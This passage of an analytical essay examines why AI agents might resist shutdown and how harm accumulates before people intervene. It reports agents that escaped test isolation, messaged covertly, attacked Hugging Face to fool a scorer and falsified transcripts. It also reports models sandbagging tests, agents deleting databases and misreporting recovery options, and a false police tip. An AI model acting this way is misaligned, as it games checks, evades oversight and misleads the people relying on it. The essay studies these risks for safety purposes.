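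Thornley's third theorem also accounts for time and what the agent must give up, and it provides the most direct support for premise 2. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, which requires little patience. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or spends one period discovering nothing and then shuts down. It then ranks discovering 50 facts and shutting down no higher than discovering 50 facts, idling for a period and shutting down. It ranks both below discovering nothing in the first period and 101 facts in the second. So the agent would give up all 50 facts if doing so postponed the shutdown by one period.

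A more patient agent would give up more facts now to postpone its shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 101 later facts are worth about 91 present ones, so the agent would give up as many as 90 to get them. With a factor of 0.99, it would give up as many as 99. These figures assume the agent gains only one extra period, and an agent that could postpone shutdown for longer would have more to gain.

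Under the general form of the theorem, patient agents will accept some loss to prevent *or cause* a shutdown. If an agent expects negative scores in the coming periods, patience gives it more reason to bring the shutdown forward. Premise 2 therefore also needs the assumption that running usually scores better than stopping. That is plausible for agents that accumulate savings, sales or facts, but less so for one that is penalized for every error.

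An agent that will leave the button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so the theorems also show where a designer might look for a solution. Thornley is exploring agents that break *completeness*, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent choose it, but an agent with a gap in its preferences may still have no preference. Such an agent could therefore have preferences among short runs and among long runs, but none between a short run and a long one. But Thornley found no condition that a useful agent could clearly be trained to break in a way that would clearly keep it from interfering with the button.

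Developers might instead train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the aversion covered every method. An agent that has learned not to block access to the button could still build a decoy button, or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak. If it subtracts a fixed 50 units from the value of interfering, an agent that gains 1 unit a period has reason to override it once *g* exceeds about 0.98. Making the agent less patient would help, but would also tend to make it less useful.

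### Why testing may not reveal the danger

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies the incentive argument to long-term planning agents, especially those that plan over long horizons far better than people do. The paper is mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by making actions that earn a numerical reward more likely. One of its examples, quoted in the blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), is an agent that a company rewards for making a profit on an online retail platform.

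The company controls the reward and can withhold it. If the agent's objective is to maximize its total reward over a long period, it does best when nobody can withhold that reward, so it has a strong incentive to remove people's control if it gets the chance. Cohen (2026), in a talk titled *The loss of control of AI*, adds the condition that the agent must be confident of success, because it could lose the rewards it already expects if the attempt fails.

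Cohen's argument needs two further assumptions to reach its most extreme outcome, in which the agent leaves people without the energy they need to survive. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in which he explains the argument for general readers, assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat people in direct competition. A retail agent could have an incentive to avoid being switched off even if neither assumption were true. For example, it might hide bad sales figures from a manager who would otherwise switch it off.

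Cohen, Kolt and colleagues think testing is unlikely to expose these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents, so they propose banning such agents. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from Cohen's institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains that testers would have to give a system a chance to escape human control to find out whether it would.

A test that safely imitates that chance works only if the system can't recognize it as a test. Suppose an agent gains 10 units by misbehaving in a test, after which its developers scrap it, while behaving well leads to an endless deployment worth 1 unit per period. An agent that recognizes the test has reason to behave well if *g* is above 0.91, so only impatient agents fail. A good result is then least informative about patient agents, which have the most reason to avoid shutdown under premise 2.

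IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that models which recognize a test may change their behaviour to appear less dangerous, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests of hazardous abilities. But a model can do this only if it can tell tests from real use, and the tests become useless only if it can do so reliably. Developers can disguise tests as ordinary work, and they can study less capable models that fail to hide what they are doing. Cohen and colleagues' pessimism about testing is therefore more convincing for future agents than for present ones.

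### Having a reason and acting on it

A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown and still not act on it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve many different goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

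He argues that the theorems do not provide evidence for a third and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Several theorems assume that agents are clever enough to defeat humanity, but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that cannot fully explain even human thinking. They also tend to assume that agents have little moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments.

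Premise 2 requires much less than the claim Thorstad attacks, because a system can gain from staying on even if it has no prospect of ruling the world. Thorstad himself says some of the theorems show that agents try to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, though not that they seek power. His objection therefore weakens the part of premise 2 about gathering resources, which needs separate evidence, more than the part about staying on.

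The bank example shows that a system's other aims can outweigh the gain. Whether they still do so over longer horizons depends on their form. A large enough gain outweighs a fixed penalty for disobeying the owner, as with Thornley's trained aversion. But if a rule excludes interference from the agent's options, as many people exclude bank robbery from theirs, the size of the gain doesn't matter, because the agent never compares interference with anything. Whether developers can build such a rule into an AI system, and make it cover every form of interference, is an open engineering problem.

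Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume little about AI designers. Turner's count includes huge numbers of reward functions that nobody would choose, so learning that most of them are dangerous shows at most that designers should choose carefully. Turner and colleagues had suspected in 2019 that more realistic goals would also favour seeking power. One of their examples is an agent that earns a reward each time it cleans a room. A sensible designer might build such an agent, and it could earn no more rewards after being shut down.

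The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined what to expect of an agent when almost nothing is known about its goals. By Thorstad's account, Gallow found that agents would tend to do only a few of the things usually expected of them: keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. This *instrumental divergence* undermines the idea that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek resources.

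Two of the three tendencies in Gallow's result favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown removes nearly all of an agent's options and people often change the agent's goals afterwards. The third may favour accepting shutdown, because the outcome of trying to disable the switch is harder to predict than the outcome of letting people use it. The result therefore gives premise 2 only a little support when an agent's goals are unknown. The case is considerably stronger for an agent known to have a long-term goal that only its own continued work can achieve.

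### Trained models may not maximize anything

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that seeks reward. *Existential risks from AI?* argues that a reward in the psychological sense can make the response that led to it more likely without the learner valuing the reward or trying to get more of it. The post adds that a system designed to seek rewards would do its task no better and might do it worse, because other sources of reward could distract it.

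Thorstad makes a related distinction between what training optimizes and what the trained system optimizes, if anything. A language model trained to produce human-like text need not have the goal of producing such text, let alone a goal for years ahead. This is the most serious objection to applying the theorems to today's agents, which developers build from language models. If an agent has learned thousands of separate habits that work well together, it may have no single measure that a discount factor could apply to.

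But an agent can have this incentive without maximizing reward. Cohen and colleagues extend their argument to long-term planning agents in general, and Thornley's theorems require only that an agent act as if it ranked outcomes consistently. Agents that can finish a working week's worth of software development already choose some early steps for the sake of later ones. That is enough for a weak form of premise 2, since an agent shut down partway through a long task cannot finish it.

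An agent's incentive to avoid being switched off depends on how far ahead its goal extends, and the ability to do long tasks doesn't determine that. An agent trained on week-long projects may have no reason to keep running after a project ends. If its user then tells it to make a shop as profitable as possible over five years, the instruction gives it a longer goal, provided it plans for those years rather than just working through the next item on a list.

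In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. This alone does not show long-range planning, because an agent that looks only a few minutes ahead also has reason to stay on if it is about to finish a task. A model may also have learned in training that getting past obstacles leads to success, and treat shutdown as another obstacle. What models write about shutdown is even weaker evidence of long-range planning. Thornley cites 2022 research in which language models expressed a desire to avoid shutdown so that they could pursue their goals, but a model can learn that reasoning from its training text without acting on it.

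To test premise 2, researchers would have to vary the horizon. They could give the same model tasks with an hour, a day or a month of work left, and let it avoid a shutdown by giving up some of its progress. If the model gives up more when more work lies ahead, with the same instructions and chance of success, its behaviour fits the discounting argument. If it interferes equally often in every case, habit is a more likely explanation.

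### A system that is unsure of its objective

The systems described so far treat their own measure of success as correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that a system can instead have an incentive to let a person switch it off when it is trying to do what that person wants but is unsure what that is.

In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action would benefit the person by 10 units and a 30% chance that it would harm her by 20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 unit on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the person knows which case is true and always chooses well, waiting is worth 7 units on average, because she allows the action only when it would benefit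 her. The robot therefore does best to wait and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. A robot that seeks the person's benefit never loses by waiting for the decision of someone who always chooses rationally, and it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the decision gives it useful information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the same uncertainty by drawing the action's value at random at the start and revealing it only to the person.

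People do make mistakes, so whether the robot should wait for the person's decision also depends on how confident it is that the action is good. Suppose she is equally likely to choose wrongly whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting still beats acting as long as she is wrong less than 46% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if her error rate is below about 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person first signals her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

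This design also means that a longer horizon does not by itself give the robot more reason to avoid being switched off. If a longer horizon multiplies the action's possible benefit and harm by a hundred, the 46% and 10% thresholds stay the same because both have grown by the same factor. The horizon matters again only when the robot thinks the person's error rate exceeds the threshold. The robot then expects to gain by overriding her, and a longer horizon increases that gain, so it would accept larger losses to do so.

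The game covers a single decision, but an agent that works for someone for a year will keep learning about her. As it becomes more certain of what she wants, it takes fewer mistakes on her part to make overriding her look better than deferring to her, which is dangerous if the agent has become certain of something false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the agent can learn what she wants in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

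The result depends above all on the robot having the right aim, which is to benefit the person, even though it is unsure what that involves. The agent that bought supplies for the manufacturer aimed instead for a smaller bill. It had no doubt that smaller was better, so it could have learned nothing useful from the owner's decision to switch it off.

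## How much harm is done before anyone intervenes

The owner could have switched off the purchasing agent on any day of the year. The factory lost its suppliers because nobody saw a reason to switch the agent off until the quarterly accounts came in. Premise 3 is about the harm that accumulates before anyone sees a reason to intervene.

### Adding up the harm

If people take two days to notice a problem, two more to decide to stop the system and two more to carry out the stop, the intervention delay is six days. Saving a day on any of the three steps helps equally.

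Call the delay *D*, and let *r*(*t*) be the harm the system does per day at time *t*. The total harm is then

*H* = ∫₀ᴰ *r*(*t*) d*t* + *A*

The integral adds up the daily harm between the first harmful action and the stop. *A*, the aftermath, is any harm that continues after the stop, such as the cost of orders the system has already placed. *H* includes all of this harm, even harm that someone can later undo.

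Suppose one team stops a system after 5 days and another takes 30. If the system does harm at a constant rate, the slower team allows six times as much harm. If the rate doubles every 5 days, the slower team allows 63 times as much, because each five-day period adds twice the harm of the one before (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63).

Harm can grow like this when a system keeps gaining access or more copies of it join in, but such growth eventually stops. The table shows total harm, in the same units, for four patterns.

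| Harm in each five-day period | After 5 days | After 15 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Keeps doubling | 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Doubles until it reaches 8, then stays there | 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Doubles until it reaches 8, then drops to zero | 1 | 7 | 15 |

If the rate of harm levels off but stays high, the system does as much damage each day as the day before, so stopping it late still prevents a lot of harm. But if harm drops to zero because the system has run out of things to damage, stopping it on day 30 prevents nothing. The wiped production database is an extreme example.

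The pattern also determines how much harm a faster response prevents. If harm occurs at a constant rate, cutting a 30-day delay to 25 days prevents a sixth of it. If the rate doubles every five days, the same cut prevents about half.

Autonomy mainly lengthens the time people take to notice harm. If a manager looks at an agent's work once a week and harm can begin at any moment, the harm continues for three and a half days on average before she looks again. With quarterly reviews, the average is about a month and a half. If she has to approve each step, she may catch the problem before it does any harm.

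Even a timely review may be misleading when an AI system has a longer planning horizon. For example, the accounts for the buying agent's first quarter would show the contracts it cancelled as savings.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A simple program can do great harm without any long-range plan. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in the first 45 minutes of trading while processing 212 customer orders. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that the software could not recognise when it had filled an order.

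The mistake cost Knight more than $460 million and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so at that rate ten minutes of discussion about what to do would have cost about $100 million. This average is crude because part of such a loss depends on the price a firm gets for the unwanted shares. The formula counts that part as aftermath.

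Knight's software looked no further ahead than the order it was working on, but it had almost complete autonomy. The SEC (2013), which regulates US stock markets, found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards to limit the risks of its market access and had not reviewed its controls properly. The loss came from speed and missing checks rather than planning. It therefore supports the claim that harm grows with autonomy, but not the claim that harm grows with planning horizon. It doesn't contradict the second claim either, because that claim compares systems that are otherwise alike.

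Knight also had warnings. The law firm Seward & Kissel mentions 97 messages from one of Knight's internal systems, and IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* reports the SEC's finding that Knight ignored dozens of error messages. More messages would not have shortened the delay unless someone had the job of reading them and the authority to halt trading.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

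In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could attack software, and OpenAI ran them without some of its usual safeguards. It intended the agents to have no internet access or contact with one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

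| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. This is the first of the unsanctioned messages. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and sees agents using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a test and advise that the test does not have to stop. |
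| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the agents' messages. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests. |
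| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident to the public. |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack.

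The length of the delay depends on which action counts as the first harmful one. The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first message, a note about a missing file that did little harm. The alert came 15 days after the internal service outage and eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI lost time noticing the attack, deciding what to do and shutting the model down. Some of its staff had seen related behaviour in May, but it still noticed the attack late. On 27 June it had the information it needed to stop the test but decided not to. According to its technical report, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the alert of 19 July, but took longer to shut down everything connected with the model. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on that family of models was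 shut down, but OpenAI later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

### How many agents took part, and what they damaged

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The researchers also counted about 700 agents that joined the attack, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

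More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of its first message on 8 July. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and soon, at the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the board were taking part in it. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity dropped partly for that reason and partly because the attack was producing nothing the agents could use.

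Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, so OpenAI's intervention on 19 July came too late to limit that attack. A faster response after 13 July would mainly have protected OpenAI itself, because agents spent the following days working their way into its internal systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

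At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Someone reviewing the agents' work once a day could have missed most of it.

The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and added that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. In a hospital, harm would have accumulated faster over the same delay before anyone intervened.

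### Pausing after 30 minutes of doubt

OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also would not have been enough by itself, as the events of 27 June show.

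OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, a test could continue while staff were unsure what an alert meant. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once, which should shorten the time it takes to carry out a pause.

Thirty minutes is short compared with the 13 hours in which agents did much of the damage at Hugging Face, but a delay that long at Knight Capital would have cost about $300 million. Only an automatic stop can help when harm happens that fast, and OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. The system blocks the action before it runs, ends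 the task and alerts a human. The delay is practically zero for attempts it recognises.

### A late stop and a short-term goal

OpenAI intervened late, but no published account shows that the agents kept running after a stop order. When OpenAI stopped the tests, the agents in them stopped. The messages reappeared on 8 July after OpenAI had repaired a service and restarted the tests itself. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down a model version that staff had missed in the first round, and no account suggests that the agents had hidden it.

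Stopping the agents still left work to do. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had used access keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator rights. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If responders had ended the tests but left those accounts in place, later agents might have used them too, and the resulting harm would have counted towards the aftermath.

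The agents were also pursuing a test score rather than a distant goal. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues later corrected this account. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding one another. They expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer OpenAI used made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

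This limits what we can learn from the incident about planning horizon. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which shows they were willing to give something up for a later gain, but the gain was still a pass on the same set of tests. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, so part of what looks like determination may be habit. As at Knight Capital, the harm grew because fast systems acted for a long time without an effective check.

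Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls describing this behaviour as "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) blames a failure of operational security. OpenAI had put a model that was good at breaking into systems in an environment not designed to hold hostile code, and had given all the supposedly isolated agents access to the same network-connected service.

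The agents were using forbidden means to try to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. The record doesn't show that they had turned against their makers for purposes of their own, which is what "rogue" suggests. Horatau is also right about the security, but weak isolation did harm only because agents searched for a way out and used it. Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical in their written reasoning, and refused to take part.

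The dispute matters more for the probability of such an incident than for its severity. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software, and found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. Once harm has begun, however, it accumulates in the same way whether the fault lies with the model or with the security around it.

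### A long delay that did little harm

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model used the police form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia to send a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer.

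Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model had sent it 81 days earlier. The police described a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called "unacceptable".

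The 81 days were about 2,600 times as long as Knight Capital's 45 minutes, but hardly any damage occurred because the harm rate was close to zero. The rate was low because of a spam filter at the police department, not because of Anthropic's own monitoring. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, police would have spent hours looking for a witness who did not exist. Switching off the model would not have prevented that search, because the model needed only a moment to send the tip and the search would have required nothing more from it.

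Anthropic's report also described models that exploited flaws in outside servers and others that got around restrictions on paid data. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This makes its tests somewhat less realistic, but removes the most direct route to harm outside the company while people are still learning what to look for.

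### More time also means more chances to notice

Premise 3 seems to overlook that the longer a harmful system runs, the more chances people have to catch it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it each day and stop it as soon as they do, the chance that it is still running after 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. People would therefore stop most such systems within a month.

At a constant harm rate, a system that could run for up to 5 days would do about 4.5 days' worth of harm on average, and one that could run for up to 30 days would do about 15.7 days' worth. The average harm therefore rises about 3.5-fold when the maximum running time rises sixfold.

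Detection helps less when the rate of harm is growing. If that rate doubles every five days, it grows by about 15% a day, while the share of cases that remain unnoticed shrinks by only 5% a day. Each day therefore adds about 9% more to the average harm than the day before. Over 30 days, the average harm is about 23 times what it is over 5 days, compared with 63 times without detection. About two-thirds of that 30-day harm comes from the 21% of cases that nobody notices all month. To offset growth this fast, people would need at least a 13% chance of noticing each day.

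The objection is more persuasive if the chance of noticing rises with the harm, as it often should. The more an agent does, the more likely some side effect will give it away. The agents at OpenAI drew attention to themselves by knocking out a service. Techdirt describes another case from 2026, in which an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing created fake identities to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code. The institute's alarm first went off because of how the agent had bypassed some network restrictions. Harm that doubles six times without anyone noticing is therefore most plausible when the system's actions look like normal work.

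However, people can see a signal without understanding it. OpenAI had earlier signals in the observations of late May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of early July before the alert that led it to stop the tests permanently. Suppose people have a 5% chance of seeing a signal each day, but only one signal in four leads to a stop. The daily chance of a stop is then 1.25%, and about 69% of cases are still running after 30 days.

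The calculation also assumes that people get a new chance to notice each case every day, which is too optimistic if the monitoring has a permanent gap. If people have a 10% daily chance of noticing each case in one half and no chance of noticing any in the other half, the average chance on the first day is still 5%. But after 30 days, about 52% of cases remain unnoticed, almost all of them in the half that nobody could notice. OpenAI's tests had a gap of this sort, because the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes New York Times reporting that two employees had told executives months earlier that they were worried about inadequate monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

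Even complete coverage can leave people with more alerts than they can handle. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of records. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand, a million records produce about a thousand false alarms, and someone has to find the real alarms among them. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff would have to clear each severe alarm quickly or halt work. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

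Agents can also make the records less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts by making one command look like another. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about this always targeted the automated scorer, not people. But anyone who later used those transcripts to find out what the agents had done would have read the falsified version.

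## Which harms can be undone

The total harm *H* includes damage that people can later repair, but Premise 4 is only about irreversible harm. If a system misfiles a thousand invoices, a clerk can refile them. But a patient who has been given a fatal dose will still die even if someone switches the system off a second later.

### From a deleted file to a death

Harm is easy to reverse when undoing it takes little money and work compared with the size of the harm. It is hard to reverse when people can undo it only by spending a lot of money or redoing a lot of work. The table sorts some examples.

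| Harm | What people can do afterwards | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted file with a working backup | Restore the copy | Cheaply reversible |
| Deleted work with no backup, raw material intact | Do the work again | Reversible at great cost |
| Leaked passwords | Replace them | Cheap for one user, costly for thousands |
| Leaked medical records | Try to limit the spread | Irreversible |
| Published model weights | Withdraw the original, but not other people's copies | Irreversible once others have copies |
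| Deaths | Compensate the families | Irreversible |

The Swedish edition of the reality show *The Challenge* is an example of harm that takes a lot of work to repair. In October 2026, weeks before the premiere, its makers lost the finished season and found that the backup had failed. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). Either way, the editors have to recut the whole season from raw footage (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*), and TV4 has put the premiere off until 2027.

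Nobody can take back leaked information, but people can sometimes make it useless. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, and decrypted the stored settings of up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Such settings often contain passwords and access keys, which are useless to a thief once their owners replace them. A patient, however, cannot replace a leaked medical history. Similarly, a developer whose model weights leak can train a better model, but the old file still works for anyone who has it.

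Irreversible harm can be minor. The sender of an embarrassing email cannot unsend it, but a month later it may not matter to anyone. Even when people reverse a harm, some of it usually remains, if only the time they spent without what they had lost. Premise 4 therefore matters most when the harm that remains is large.

### A database that came back

The wiped production database that Stix and colleagues mention belonged to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying out a coding agent from Replit in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told him that it had destroyed months of work in seconds.

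In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a *rollback*, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it recovered the data. Replit's introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes, already stated that a rollback covers database changes.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about its recovery options. No published evidence shows which. If he had believed the answer, he might have given up on data that was still there, so a false report could have made an easily reversible loss permanent.

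The loss was easy to reverse only because Replit had saved earlier versions before the agent deleted anything. Without them, the same command would have destroyed the data permanently. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced better rollbacks, automatic separation of test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The last two changes make such a deletion less likely, while better rollbacks make it less harmful.

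In April 2026 another company came closer to losing its data permanently. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent needed a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover anything, but then restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports.

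Customers who deleted data by hand on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Deletion commands sent by programs, including the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that this kind of deletion was permanent. PocketOS might well have accepted the same answer. The recovery did not undo the disruption to PocketOS's clients, which lasted more than 30 hours.

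In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and the backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups can fully reverse such a loss only if they are recent and complete and the AI system cannot delete them too.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research rate loss-of-control scenarios by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) and severity (how many people it affects, and how badly). Irreversibility differs from both. If a machine gives one patient a fatal dose and then stops, the death is permanent even though there is nothing left to interrupt. A program that slows down thousands of office computers may take months to remove but leave no lasting damage.

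Their three degrees of loss of control combine the two scales. The Replit deletion is only a deviation, because it was easy to contain and did far less than $1.4 billion in damage. Of the 12 scenarios that they could price, eight are bounded loss of control, and the other four are strict because they end in human extinction.

To place a scenario on the chart, Stix and colleagues estimated its economic cost *C* in dollars and converted it into a score:

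score = 100 × log₁₀(*C*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, every doubling of the cost adds about two points. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. The table applies the formula to five of their estimates.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system hacks financial systems and steals "billions" | The scenario's own wording | $3 billion | 64 |
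| Email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful | One year of extra medical costs in the US | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | Fall in world output, 1929–1932 | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Engineered pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | Average of total world wealth and an older published estimate | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

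The estimates are rough. For a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of hospitals and ports, Stix and colleagues scaled up the damage from two hurricanes and got a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. That twentyfold range covers only about nine points on the chart. A bad guess therefore doesn't change a score much, but disasters that cause very different amounts of damage also get similar scores.

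Premise 4 faces a greater difficulty because the same cost also sets the persistence score. The pandemic gets 96 for persistence and extinction gets 100, although only the pandemic would leave survivors who could end it. The cost estimates also leave out much of the duration that persistence should measure. In the email scenario, it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern, but the estimate covers one year. The economic shutdown brings "decades of economic dislocation", but its estimate is based on three years of the Great Depression, which Stix and colleagues call extremely conservative.

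The scores can distinguish a large theft from a global pandemic, but they can't show which of two comparable disasters would be harder to stop, let alone repair. Stix and colleagues present the chart as experimental and invite others to find a better measure than economic cost.

### Why irreversibility justifies extra caution

The economists Arrow and Fisher studied decisions about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that someone who may learn more later has an additional reason not to do something irreversible now, even if they are not averse to risk.

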